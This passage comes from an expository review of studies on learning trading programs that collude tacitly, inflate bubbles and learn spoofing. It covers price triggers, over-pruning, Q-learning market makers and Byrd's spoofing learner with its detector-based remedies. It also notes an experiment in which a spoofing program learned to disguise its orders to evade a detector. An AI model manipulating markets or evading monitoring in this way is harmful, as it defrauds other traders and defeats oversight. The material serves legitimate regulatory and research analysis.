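A trader who cannot see rivals' orders can still react to the price. In a price-trigger strategy, which Green and Porter introduced in 1984, traders hold back as long as the price stays within the range that restraint and ordinary noise would produce. If it leaves that range, they trade aggressively for a while. This sometimes punishes traders who did not cheat, since a large noise order moves the price just as cheating does. But if traders never reacted to such prices, they could cheat without being punished.

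The strategy works only if cheating shows up in the price. If the surprise is 1 and one trader switches from the cartel order to the competitive one, the price moves by an extra 0.083. This is obvious in the main low-noise market, where the standard deviation of the noise orders is 0.1 and a typical one moves the price by 0.0002. If the standard deviation is 100, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.2, which hides the switch.

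Under Kyle's pricing rule, less noise would not help informed traders collude. Orders become more revealing, so the market maker raises the price impact, and the informed traders shrink their orders in proportion to the noise. With two competing traders, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.47 however small the noise is. Dou and colleagues accordingly prove that an equilibrium with price triggers requires both low noise and a strong presence of investors who ignore news.

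Their programs behaved much as this theory predicts. After the programs had learned, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the informed traders. When the noise order was 0.25% of a typical informed order, the programs did not react on average. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after that. The reaction starts at a threshold and then barely depends on the size of the shock, which distinguishes a trigger from a gradual adjustment.

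A second test forced one program to order more for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. A third test removed the last price from what the programs could observe, and the index fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence of the three because the programs still had the same 15 orders to choose from, which rules out the short menu as the explanation for the 0.75.

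The trigger develops because some estimates in the table change sooner than others. Against a rival that chooses at random, large orders earn the most, and the competitive order earns about 9% more than the cartel order. Both programs choose mostly at random early on, so their estimates come to rank large orders highest after any price. Once random choices become rare, the programs place large orders against each other, the price moves strongly with the value, and profits fall to the competitive level.

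The estimates for large orders then decline in every row, including those where the last price had moved only moderately. A large order in those rows earns little and leads back to the rows with strong price moves, where profits are poor. Dou and colleagues explain that the programs seldom try small orders in the moderate rows, so the estimates for small orders stay roughly where early exploration left them. Eventually the estimates for large orders fall below those for small ones. Both programs then start to hold back after a moderate price, which keeps the next price moderate and raises the estimate for holding back. After a strong price move they still prefer large orders, and that preference now serves as the punishment. The preference is left over from an earlier competitive phase, as in the two-price game of den Boer and colleagues.

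Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence", but stress that the programs only recognise patterns and do not reason about their rivals. They also concede that the learned strategies are not a full equilibrium of the repeated game, since their checks found only that no small change of strategy would raise profits. In a later audit, Tran and Yu found no punishment among Q-learning traders in the main setting, so the result does not hold in every market of this kind.

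### Dropping a good order after bad luck

When noise is high, the programs still earn more than the competitive profit, but they do not punish a rival for deviating. Dou and colleagues repeated the forced deviation with a noise level of 100. The program forced to order more went back to its usual order in the next period, and its rival did not react, even though the deviation had cost the rival money. Each program could have gained by ordering more, but neither did because their tables undervalued large orders.

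Suppose the surprise is 1, price impact is 0.002 and the rival places the cartel order of 125. A program earns an average of 69.4 if it orders the competitive amount, 167, and 62.5 if it orders 125. Its estimates start out correct, so it orders 167. Each unit of noise orders in the same direction then raises the price it pays and reduces its profit by 0.333. A learning rate of 0.1 makes the effect visible quickly. Later profits do not affect the comparison, because the next price is mostly noise whatever the program does.

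| Period | Noise order | Profit from ordering 167 | New estimate for 167 | Estimate for 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| 1 | +150 | 19.4 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 2 | +200 | 2.8 | 58.3 | 62.5 |

After two unlucky periods, the program switches from ordering 167 to ordering 125. Because it no longer orders 167, its estimate for that order stays at 58.3, about 11 below the true value. Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise orders had been −150 and −200, the estimate would have risen to 80.6 and the program would have kept ordering 167. After twenty average periods, the estimate would have fallen back to about 71.

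Noise can also lower the estimate for a smaller order. If the estimate for 125 drops below 58.3, the program returns to 167 and may correct its mistake. But the same two noise orders would have lowered the estimate for 125 by only 8.4, compared with 11.2 for 167. Larger orders are more exposed to noise, so their estimates vary more and more often end up too low for the program to try them again. This over-pruning bias makes the program act as if it were averse to risk, although its reward contains no penalty for risk. Since both programs drop large orders, each gains from the other's mistake, and Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

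Even a million random trials of each order do not prevent this, because a constant learning rate gives old experience less and less weight. At a rate of 0.01, an estimate is about as reliable as an average of 200 observations, however many the program has made. Dou and colleagues confirm that programs learn to trade aggressively in the same noisy market if the learning rate is close enough to zero.

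Random choice, which would score 0.68 on the index, is a more serious rival explanation here than at low noise. If noise prevented the programs from learning at all, they would settle on arbitrary orders and still appear collusive. The reported profits suggest that more than this is happening. At a noise level of 250, each program earned about 54.5, whereas random choice would have earned about 53. The formulas give a competitive profit of 48.9 and a cartel profit of 55.0 in this market, so the programs' index was around 0.9.

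### Noise, patience and who pays

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market, which helps to tell them apart. The table shows how the index changed in the simulations of Dou and colleagues:

| Change | Low noise, price triggers | High noise, over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| Discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 | Rises | Hardly changes |
| More traders, from two to nine | Falls from four traders on | Falls |
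| Higher learning rate | Depends on how much the programs explore | Rises |

Collusion follows a U-shaped curve as noise rises, because noise weakens price triggers but strengthens over-pruning. Price triggers dominate up to a noise level of about 3, and over-pruning dominates from about 20. Between those levels, the price is already too noisy to reveal cheating, but bad luck is not yet severe enough to make traders abandon large orders. Goldstein says collusion appears when noise is low and when it is high, "but not in the middle". The 2025 paper, however, describes profits above the competitive level at every noise level, with the smallest excess in the middle range.

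At low noise, each informed trader earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. Those investors would have lost about 98 if the informed traders had competed, so collusion cost them roughly 10 more. Noise traders lost almost nothing.

At a noise level of 100, the investors who ignore news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. At 250, the noise traders lost 125, while the investors who ignore news gained 16 by selling to them at inflated prices and buying from them at depressed ones. The noise traders' loss is price impact times the variance of their orders, 0.002 × 100² = 20 in the first case, and does not depend on what the informed traders do. As long as price impact is fixed in this way, the extra profit from collusion through over-pruning comes from the investors who ignore news, not from the noise traders. At a noise level of 250, the investors who ignore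 news would have gained about 27 instead of 16 if the informed traders had competed.

When few such investors are present, Dou and colleagues report, the informed traders earn their profits mainly from noise traders.

### How much depends on the set-up

The tiny state does not seem to cause the collusion, since Dou and colleagues found that giving the programs longer histories or past order totals strengthened the price triggers and raised profits. The kind of information the programs observe matters more than the amount. Both programs know the current value exactly and learn the last value before they trade again, so they can judge whether the last price was suspicious. If their information differed, a program could mistake a rival's response to better news for cheating. The published tests of price triggers do not cover that case.

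The evidence on markets with few investors who ignore news is weaker than it looks. The simulations for this case set ξ to 5 and showed no punishment even at a noise level of 0.1. Dou and colleagues attribute this to Kyle's pricing rule, which makes the price uninformative. But in their pricing formula, a ξ of 5 puts a weight of only 0.4% on the best estimate of the value. Price impact is then about 0.2, and a noise level of 0.1 has the same relative effect as a level of 10 in the main market, which is in the middle range where price triggers are already failing. The proof that triggers cannot work under Kyle's rule still holds, but these simulations do not test it.

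All the programs in the baseline used the same method with the same settings. Dou and colleagues consider this helpful for both kinds of collusion but not necessary. They expect real trading firms to end up with similar programs because many build on the same underlying models. When they let the programs learn their own learning rates, the programs tended to settle on cruder learning, although any one of them could have earned more by switching to a better method alone. But a firm that tested a lower learning rate against its rivals' programs would see the gain and have good reason to switch, so over-pruning looks fragile wherever firms compete on software quality.

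Studies of simpler learners disagree about how much non-competitive prices depend on traders being similar and few in number. Cartea and co-authors used bandit algorithms, which keep a running score for each action and observe no state. According to Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, they found that prices above the competitive level seemed to require all traders to use the same algorithm and start learning at the same time, and that five competitors were enough to eliminate such prices. In Pastushkov's own simulation, 100 bandit learners decided whether to pay for information and what share of their wealth to invest, and non-competitive prices still arose frequently. However, Cartea and co-authors studied dealers who set prices, whereas Pastushkov's traders bid for a fixed supply of shares, so smaller bids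 by everyone lowered the price they all paid.

Training time raises another doubt. At one trade a second around the clock, 20 million periods take about eight months and 50 billion take nearly 1,600 years. Hao Yang, who discussed the paper by Dou and colleagues at a workshop, asked whether firms would really train offline for that long, and whether they would have enough observations when market conditions keep changing. The researchers reply that hedge funds already train trading programs in simulated markets. Goldstein adds that the usual worry about laboratory experiments, that people behave differently outside them, hardly applies to programs that cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. This answers only part of Yang's objection, because a program that acts the same way in both may still face different rivals in the real market. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and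 colleagues lost most of their collusion when they faced new rivals.

Yang found risk aversion the more persuasive explanation and pointed to similar results elsewhere. In a simulated currency crisis, for example, speculators using Q-learning attacked the currency less often and so avoided setting off the crisis. This makes it seem less likely that over-pruning is peculiar to one trading model. Yang also suggested that Q-learners may settle into a stable spread of strategies rather than a single one, in which case an average index can hide large differences between markets.

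Others object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. The objection is weak when applied to price triggers, because tacit collusion by definition involves no agreement. It is stronger when applied to over-pruning, where no program punishes another and each is wrong about what it could earn. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in the sense used by Calvano and colleagues. Dou and colleagues' definition requires only profits above the competitive level and the option of a short-term gain at the others' expense.

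Regulators could prevent price triggers by limiting what trading programs may remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could also make over-pruning worse by leaving the programs with cruder estimates. Regulators would first have to find out which mechanism was at work, for instance by checking whether rivals react after one program trades more heavily.

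## Do learning market makers and learners that plan ahead also coordinate?

In Dou and colleagues' market, a fixed formula set the price and only the informed traders learned. Real market makers choose their quotes, and in a thin market there may be only two or three of them. If they are learning programs, the main question for other traders is whether they compete to narrow the spread.

### Two market makers who stop undercutting too soon

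In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025), two Q-learners sell an asset that turns out to be worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Clients arrive one at a time, each wanting one share. A client values the share at its true worth plus a personal amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. Each Q-learner quotes a price, and the client buys at the lower price unless it exceeds the client's valuation. If the quotes are equal, the Q-learners split the sale.

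Clients are more likely to buy when the asset is worth 4, a problem called adverse selection. A seller who charged the average value of 2 would therefore lose money. Sellers break even at 2.68. With prices set in steps of 0.1, competition should bring the price down to 2.8 or lower.

After a million clients, the programs charged 4.97 on average, and all 1,000 sessions ended above the competitive price of 2.68. By the same demand formula, a monopolist would charge about 6.6. At a price of 4.97, the collusion index is therefore about 0.58 measured by price and about 0.86 measured by profit. Some clients pay more, and others give up the trade. About 45% would buy at 2.68, but only 29% buy at 4.97.

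The programs fail to discover that undercutting pays, a problem closely related to over-pruning. They cannot be punishing each other, because they have no memory of past prices or sales. If both charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, and a program that cut its price to 4.9 would earn 0.59. But a single trial at 4.9 earns nothing about 70% of the time, 0.9 about 21% of the time and 4.9 in the remaining 8%. The standard deviation is about 1.3, more than four times the gain the program has to detect. The gain is easier to detect at higher prices, so the programs do undercut each other early in training. As prices fall, the gain shrinks and the programs explore less, so the undercutting stops.

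Learning is even harder for a market maker when its rival is also experimenting with prices. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one maker's price at 5, the other learned to undercut it and reached an average price of 4.9 after about 46,000 clients.

### Better-informed clients and smaller markups

Colliard and colleagues also ran a version in which clients' valuations had the same distribution but were unrelated to the asset's worth. Sellers then break even at a price of 2. The programs charged less than before but made a larger profit on each trade, and this held for every level of client dispersion and asset volatility tested. Exposure to better-informed clients raised the price but brought it closer to cost.

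Their explanation is that informed clients make profits less noisy. These clients tend to buy when the asset is worth 4, so the lucky profit of 4.9 becomes rarer, and the variance of profit at that price falls from 2.93 to 1.81. With less noise, a program should learn more easily that undercutting pays.

But informed clients also reduce the average gain from undercutting. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge this and infer that the lower noise matters more, but their own example does not support that. At a price of 5, the gain is 0.42 (0.25 standard deviations) without informed clients and 0.29 (0.22 standard deviations) with them, so undercutting should be slightly harder to learn when clients are informed. The smaller markup appears consistently in the experiments, but lower variance alone does not explain it.

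On a real event market, informed traders may drive a learning maker away. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on recorded orders from 417 Polymarket markets. Programs trained on such data often learn to stop quoting, because their trades are disproportionately with people who know more, and a program that doesn't trade can't lose money. Lejmi's redesigned maker quoted more often and lost less than the standard one, but tests on held-out markets did not establish a positive average profit for any version. The programs also could not learn to coordinate with the other makers in the data, because recorded orders do not respond to what a program does.

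### Entrants, price steps and rare situations

In theory, two sellers are enough for full competition, but the Q-learners' spread narrowed only gradually as Colliard and colleagues raised the number of makers to ten. With more makers, each gets a smaller share of the sales at a common price, so the gain from undercutting stands out more.

Finer price steps make undercutting cheaper but give a program more prices to try. When Colliard and colleagues reduced the step from 1 to 0.1, spreads widened if they left exploration unchanged, but narrowed if they added enough to keep the number of trials per price constant. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, likewise find that large steps obstruct competition among market-making algorithms, while small ones slow learning.

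Learning market makers price least competitively in situations they have rarely met. In one variant, two clients arrived in turn before anyone learned the asset's value. A purchase by the first client suggests the asset is worth more, so the competitive price for the second rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The market makers raised their price by more, from 4.80 to 5.80, because fewer than half of the first clients bought, which gave them less practice at pricing after a purchase.

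When the asset suddenly became more volatile, the programs widened their spread from about 3 to nearly 4 within a few hundred clients, but they did not narrow it when the asset became less volatile. Bad results lower a program's estimate for its current price until another price looks better, whereas good results give the program no reason to change it.

### How much depends on the learning rule

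More exploration would solve much of the problem. Colliard and colleagues got far more competitive prices when exploration never fell below a minimum rate. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that two identical bandit algorithms always end up with supracompetitive prices if they choose deterministically, but never do in the long run if they keep choosing at random some of the time.

To test whether a firm would choose to explore more, Colliard and colleagues let one market maker switch to other learning and exploration rates while its rival kept the original ones. No alternative raised its profit by a statistically reliable amount. A maker that learns to undercut its rival earns more for a while, but the rival, losing sales, tries lower prices too, and both end up earning less. The test covered only nine combinations of settings for the same simple algorithm, so a better algorithm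 might still raise profit.

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study market makers whose learning rule leaves them with no internal regret. In hindsight, such a maker could not have gained by swapping every use of one quote for another. They prove that, under a regularity condition on the asset's value, these makers' average quotes approach the competitive ones as the price steps shrink.

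Their model also shows why a wide spread is poor evidence of collusion. The trader knows the asset's value and always trades, buying if the value is above the midpoint of the quotes and selling if it is below. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, competing makers must ask 0.625, the average value when the trader buys, and bid 0.375, the average value when the trader sells. If the range is 0 to 1, they ask 0.75 and bid 0.25. Doubling the range doubles the spread, and all makers widen their quotes together even though each only breaks even.

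### Competition without collusion?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) reports no collusion among its market makers. Each market maker decides how far from a randomly moving mid-price to place its bid and ask, and closer quotes win more of the incoming orders. One market maker, A, first trained without rivals while an adversary varied the market's volatility and order flow. Two others then trained against the finished A. B1 was trained to maximise its own profit, and B2 to minimise A's.

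| Makers in the market | Average spread |
|---|---|
| A alone | 4.96 |
| B1 alone | 4.19 |
| A and B1 | 4.62 |
| A and B2 | 4.01 |
| B1 and B2 | 3.65 |
| Two copies of B1 | 4.24 |

When A and B1 quoted in the same market, their quotes stayed apart and B1 won 63% of the orders, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of independent competition. They suggest that collusion did not appear because an outside process drives the mid-price, so the makers cannot manipulate it. But makers can all quote wide spreads around a mid-price they do not control, and Colliard and colleagues' Q-learners overcharged for an asset whose value they could not influence.

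The training procedure is a better explanation. B1 learned against a program that had stopped changing, so the two never adapted to each other. The test with a price fixed at 5 shows that even a simple Q-learner learns to undercut under those conditions. No maker could observe its rivals' quotes, which rules out direct punishment, but neither could Colliard and colleagues' programs. The tightest spreads come from B2, which is rewarded for a rival's loss, and few firms would have reason to deploy such a program.

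Two copies of B1 quoted about the same spread as one alone and together earned slightly more (442 against 437), so adding a second profit-seeking maker did not benefit traders. This is not learned collusion, because the copies had never trained together, but it is not strong evidence of competition either. Wang and colleagues give no competitive benchmark for calculating an index. In every pairing, the traders who send in the orders pay the spread. They cannot respond by trading less, because the model fixes how many orders arrive regardless of the quotes.

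### When buyer and market maker both want a higher price

The two sides of a trade can also have a common interest. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models one agent that represents all market makers and another that represents all the takers who trade with them. The maker sets how far purchases raise the price and sales lower it, and the taker chooses how much to trade. Both own cash and shares, and each tries to increase the value of its portfolio, measured at the current price.

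The model assumes that the maker earns nothing on average from carrying out trades, so each agent's expected gain is the expected price change times the number of shares it holds. If the maker holds 100 shares and the taker holds 300, an expected rise of 10 cents gives the maker an expected gain of 10 dollars and the taker 30 dollars.

Both agents learn by gradient ascent, adjusting their settings in small steps that raise their expected wealth. In the simulations, purchases came to push the price up strongly while sales shrank towards nothing. Foscari and colleagues prove that such learners reach, in finite time, strategies that push the price further and further above the path it would have followed without price impact. Neither agent needs to threaten the other, because a higher price benefits both.

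Nobody in the model loses. The gains are on paper, and the total amounts of cash and shares stay the same. To turn the gains into cash, the two sides would need an outsider to buy at the inflated price. Foscari and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and do not expect real prices to rise without limit.

They also expect the effect to disappear in prediction markets. For everyone who gains when the price of YES rises, someone on the other side loses the same amount, so makers and takers as a whole have no common interest in a higher price. This is a plausible extension of the model, but the proofs do not cover it because they rule out short positions, and a market in which holdings sum to zero needs them. Even in such a market, two bots could both hold YES at the expense of other traders. By inference, those two would share an interest in a higher price, at least until the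 contract settles.

### Speculators who plan a bubble

Pushing up a price and then selling to someone else takes more foresight. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) examines whether learning speculators can coordinate to do this. Its market contains a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means who trade against mispricing, and investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

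Goldstein calls ordinary Q-learning "reactive" because it only revises its estimates in response to past outcomes. A program that plans also predicts how an action today will change the conditions it faces later. Basic Q-learning can learn to value a purchase for the later sale it makes possible, but only after trying the whole sequence by chance often enough. A planner can take into account that buying now will attract trend followers, who will later pay more for its shares.

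The scheme begins with genuine good news. The speculators buy more than the news justifies and push the price above the asset's value. Trend followers then buy too, the speculators sell to them, and the price returns to the asset's value. The scheme works in reverse after bad news, with the speculators selling first and buying back at a lower price.

Dou and colleagues identify two obstacles. One is time inconsistency: a plan that suits every speculator at the start stops suiting them once the bubble is large. Suppose two speculators hold 100 shares each and the price has reached 13 dollars. Every 100 shares they sell lower the price by a dollar, and each sale takes place at the lowered price. After the first round of selling, trend followers start to sell as well, which takes off another 60 cents. With these invented numbers, the speculators receive:

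| | Sells half now, half later | Sells everything now |
|---|---|---|
| If the other sells half now, half later | 1,120 dollars | 1,150 dollars |
| If the other sells everything now | 1,095 dollars | 1,100 dollars |

Each speculator does better by selling everything at once, whatever the other does, but they would both earn more if both sold gradually. A speculator who foresees the rush to sell has less reason to help inflate the price.

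The other obstacle is weak punishment. If a speculator deviates and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to make the deviation costly, because there is no bubble profit to destroy when the price is close to the asset's value.

Dou and colleagues report that the planning programs in the simulations overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a compounded form of the price-trigger strategies from the earlier trading experiments. When trend following was strong, the programs settled on creating and exploiting bubbles, which made prices less stable. Goldstein shows a single path for the planning programs and contrasts it with that of reactive Q-learners, which did not produce the same pattern. Planning therefore seems to matter, but one path does not establish how often the programs coordinate or how much they earn.

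Trend followers lose by design. They buy because the price has risen, and the speculators sell to them near the top. The scheme would be much harder to repeat against traders who learned from those losses.

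## How does a profit-seeking learner come to spoof?

A spoofer can work alone, with orders that rarely trade, whereas inflating a bubble takes several speculators and a lot of real buying. A simple program can learn to spoof without planning ahead, as Byrd's stock trader, an ordinary Q-learner, did.

### A market with ten traders to mislead

Byrd filled a simulated stock exchange with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred trade at random around a private valuation of the stock. Another 500, the value traders, buy when the price is below their own valuation and sell when it is above. The remaining ten use the balance of bids and asks in the order book to predict the next price move. Only these ten react to the size of waiting orders, so a spoofer can directly mislead only them.

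The learner observes up to seven yes-or-no facts. They cover its holdings, its waiting orders, its profit target, whether the market has moved since it placed those orders, whether it bought its stock cheaply, whether buying now would be cheap, and whether selling now would exceed its loss limit.

The learner can take six actions: buy, bid, sell, cancel, do nothing, or replace its old bids with new ones near the current price. It buys and bids in set quantities. It cannot sell short, so it profits only when the price rises.

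Before training a learner, Byrd wrote two fixed strategies using these actions. The honest one earned 517 dollars per simulated day, and the spoofing one earned 48,627. The learner could therefore make money either way. It trained for ten days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more days of trading.

### How the sale teaches the earlier steps

In a spoofing sequence, only the sale makes money, so its value has to travel back to the earlier steps through the learner's updates.

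Suppose each message to the exchange costs 2 cents, the sale brings in 1.50 dollars before its own charge, the discount factor is 0.95 and all estimates start at zero. These amounts are invented, but the learning rate follows Byrd's rule: the first result of an action replaces the old estimate, the second counts for half, the third for a third, and so on down to a tenth. If the learner happens to go through the sequence four times, its estimates in dollars are:

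| Pass | Buy | Place bids | Wait | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 1.48 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

The value moves back one step per pass and reaches the purchase on the fourth pass. Until then, the learner repeats the early steps only because it is still experimenting. It picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so six actions with similar estimates each have about a one-in-six chance of being picked.

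The same bid can be harmless or misleading depending on how much stock the trader holds. A trader without stock ordinarily bids below the market to buy cheaply. Once the learner holds its full quantity, the bid has little use except to attract other buyers. The table has separate rows for these two situations, so the learner can come to value bidding in one and not in the other.

How much the learner values placing bids depends on how other traders respond. Suppose a profitable price arrives in 25% of periods when the learner displays no bids and in 75% when it does. Once its estimates settle, waiting without bids is worth $1.27 and placing bids is worth $1.29, so the learner bids. If everyone else ignored the order book, a profitable price would arrive in 25% of periods whether or not the learner bid. Waiting would then be worth $1.22 and placing bids $1.14, so the learner would stop bidding.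 The learner only needs to know that good prices tend to come sooner after it bids, not that its bids mislead anyone.

### Who lost money

Byrd compared a restricted learner, which could only buy, sell or do nothing, with one that had all six actions. The table gives average profit in dollars per trader per day, for several sizes of bid:

| Learner | Own profit | Nine slower order-book readers | Fastest order-book reader | Value traders | Random traders |
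|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| All actions, 750 shares | 23,644 | −118,565 | 63,851 | 466 | 1,493 |
| All actions, 1,500 shares | 120,997 | −546,697 | −101,012 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| All actions, 2,500 shares | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

With bids for 1,500 shares, the learner earned about 300 times as much as the restricted learner. The ten order-book readers together lost about 5 million dollars a day, but the learner received only 2.4% of that. Random traders gained 3.9 million and value traders gained 1 million.

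Byrd suggests that these other traders gained because the order-book readers had been exploiting them and no longer could. The restricted learner's results do not fit this explanation well, because in that market the order-book readers as a group already lost about $14,000 a day and the random traders already made money. It seems more likely that the misled readers bought at inflated prices and sold at depressed ones, mostly in trades with others who had nothing to do with the spoofing.

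Bids for 2,500 shares hurt the order-book readers more but earned the learner less. The learner had rare, catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to spoofing bids that were filled by accident. Such accidents cost more when the bids are larger.

### How much the design built in

The comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to cancel, because the restricted learner could not place waiting bids either. Testing a learner that could place such bids but not cancel them would have separated the two effects. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, summarises the result more exactly: the trader discovered spoofing provided that it could both place and cancel limit orders, which wait in the book at a stated price.

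The action set also gives the learner most of what it needs to spoof. One action replaces old bids with new ones near the current price, which is a step in the hand-written spoofing strategy, and one of the seven facts signals when to do it. The facts have at most 128 combinations, so with six actions the learner had no more than 768 cells to fill. Byrd also chose the size of the bids and their distance below the market. The distance made no difference in the range tested, but the size clearly did.

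The learner also had a large speed advantage. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while the order-book readers' messages took at least 21 millionths, more than 600 times as long. The readers followed a fixed rule, so they kept relying on the order book however much they lost. Real traders would probably change their rule or leave.

However, the same table also included the honest strategy, and the reward did not favour spoofing over any other source of profit. A developer with no thought of manipulation could reasonably include all of these actions. The experiment therefore shows that an innocent-looking design can produce a spoofing-like pattern. It is much weaker evidence of how often a learner that chose its own prices and quantities would find one.

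### Spoofing as a score

Byrd classifies behavior as spoofing if a neural network gives it a high score. The simulation produced 2.6 million sequences of twenty actions, 3.2% of them from a hand-written spoofer. Byrd trained the network on 64% of the sequences, and it scores new ones from 0 to 1. On about 520,000 unseen sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence. The learner with all six actions scored 0.755 on average, close to the hand-written spoofer's 0.842. The restricted learner scored almost zero, which was inevitable because it could not bid or cancel.

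The detector uses only whether each action places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. It ignores price and size, even though the size of the spoofer's orders misleads the order-book readers. This worked in the simulation because the spoofer's pattern of placing and cancelling orders differed so much from everyone else's. But the simulation had no dedicated market makers, who also cancel constantly, so the detector's near-perfect accuracy is little evidence that it could tell market makers from spoofers on a real exchange.

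A high score means that the learner's orders resemble those of one hand-written spoofer. The order-book readers' losses are evidence that the pattern also worked as spoofing does. Retraining the learner in a market without those ten traders would be a stronger test. If the pattern does work that way, both it and the extra profit should disappear.

### Two remedies

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing, in two separate ways. One lowers the reward for a profitable sale:

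new reward = reward × (1 − detector score)

A profit of 100 dollars after a sequence that scores 0.9 counts as only 10, so the earlier steps have less value to inherit.

The other re-ranks the actions without changing the reward. Before each choice, the detector scores the learner's recent history with each possible next action added. The learner then picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(Q × (1 − score)) instead of e^Q. If an action's estimate Q is 2 and its score is 0.9, its weight falls from 7.4 to 1.2. But if the estimate is −2 with the same score, the weight rises from 0.14 to 0.82, so the learner becomes more likely to try suspicious actions that it expects to lose money. Re-ranking also leaves the estimates in the table, so a learner that had profited from spoofing could return to it if someone switched the detector off.

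| Learner | Detector score | Own profit | Loss of each slower order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | 1,776 |
| All actions, no remedy | 0.755 | 61,764 | 756,587 |
| Lower reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | 86,130 |
| Re-ranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | 83,964 |

Both remedies cut the score by at least 90% and kept about a third of the profit. They also eliminated the learner's catastrophic losses. Byrd concludes that these learners made good profits without learning to spoof.

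The losses of the order-book readers make that conclusion doubtful. Each of the nine slower readers still lost more than 47 times as much as it did in the market with the restricted learner. The learner may have found a way to mislead them that the detector misses, or any large bid may mislead them, whether or not the rest of the sequence looks like spoofing. Either way, the remedies reduced the harm by nearly 90% but did not restore the market to what it was without the bids.

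Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises. Byrd also describes an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by disguising its orders as market making. Unlike Byrd, Wang and Wellman trained their program to evade the detector. But a learner whose reward depends on a detector's score still has some incentive to evade it, because a profitable sequence that scores low keeps its full reward.

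### When manipulation is on the menu

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who already knows how to spoof and has to decide whether it is worthwhile. The model is a small grid in which each square stands for a level of portfolio growth, and an obstacle represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people are trading it. The trader can buy and sell two contracts honestly or choose a "manipulative" version of each action, which can move the obstacle out of the way.

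The program is given every cost and outcome in advance and calculates the best action for each square, so it does not learn by trial and error as Byrd's learner does. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, manipulation was among the best actions in most squares. From one square, manipulation led to the goal in two steps instead of four. Raising the cost of manipulative actions from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading the best choice in every square. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective. Even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten, it was still among the best actions in some squares.

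Martínez-Miranda and colleagues therefore recommend fines. Fines are easy to apply in the grid because every manipulative action is labelled. On a real exchange, a regulator would first have to recognise the sequence as manipulation, which is the same problem that limits the detector. The model assumes that the trader can move the obstacle, so the study explains when a trader would use manipulation but not whether a program could discover it.

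### Moving the price with completed trades

A learner can also manipulate a price without cancelling anything. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave an RL agent 21 periods to trade, starting and ending with no holdings. A purchase of size v has two effects:

next price = current price + θ × v^0.1 + random shock

price paid = current price + κ × v

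Here θ is 0.0001 and κ is 0.0003. Sales work the same way in the opposite direction. The exponent of 0.1 makes manipulation possible because a large trade moves the market price only slightly more than a small one. By the researchers' formulas, a trader can buy about 0.18 units in each of 18 periods and sell 1.10 units in each of the last three. Each purchase raises the price by 0.000084, while each sale, though six times as large, lowers it by only 0.000101. The trader therefore sells at prices well above most of those it paid, and expects to gain about 0.001 after trading costs.

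That gain is tiny compared with the random shocks, whose standard deviation per period the researchers call volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the RL agent, trained on 500 rounds, with a trader that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate θ, κ and the exponent from 500 or 5,000 simulated executions. This table gives average profits over 1,000 test rounds, in units of 0.0001. The last column is for a trader that knows the true values and uses the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed:

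| Volatility | RL agent | Model-based, 500 executions | Model-based, 5,000 executions | True values known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |

At high volatility, no trader made a statistically reliable profit. At medium volatility, the RL agent did. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that the model-based trader with 5,000 executions did too, but only 5% of its 100 repetitions passed the statistical test, about what chance would produce. At low volatility, that trader could estimate the equations well and earned more than twice as much as the RL agent.

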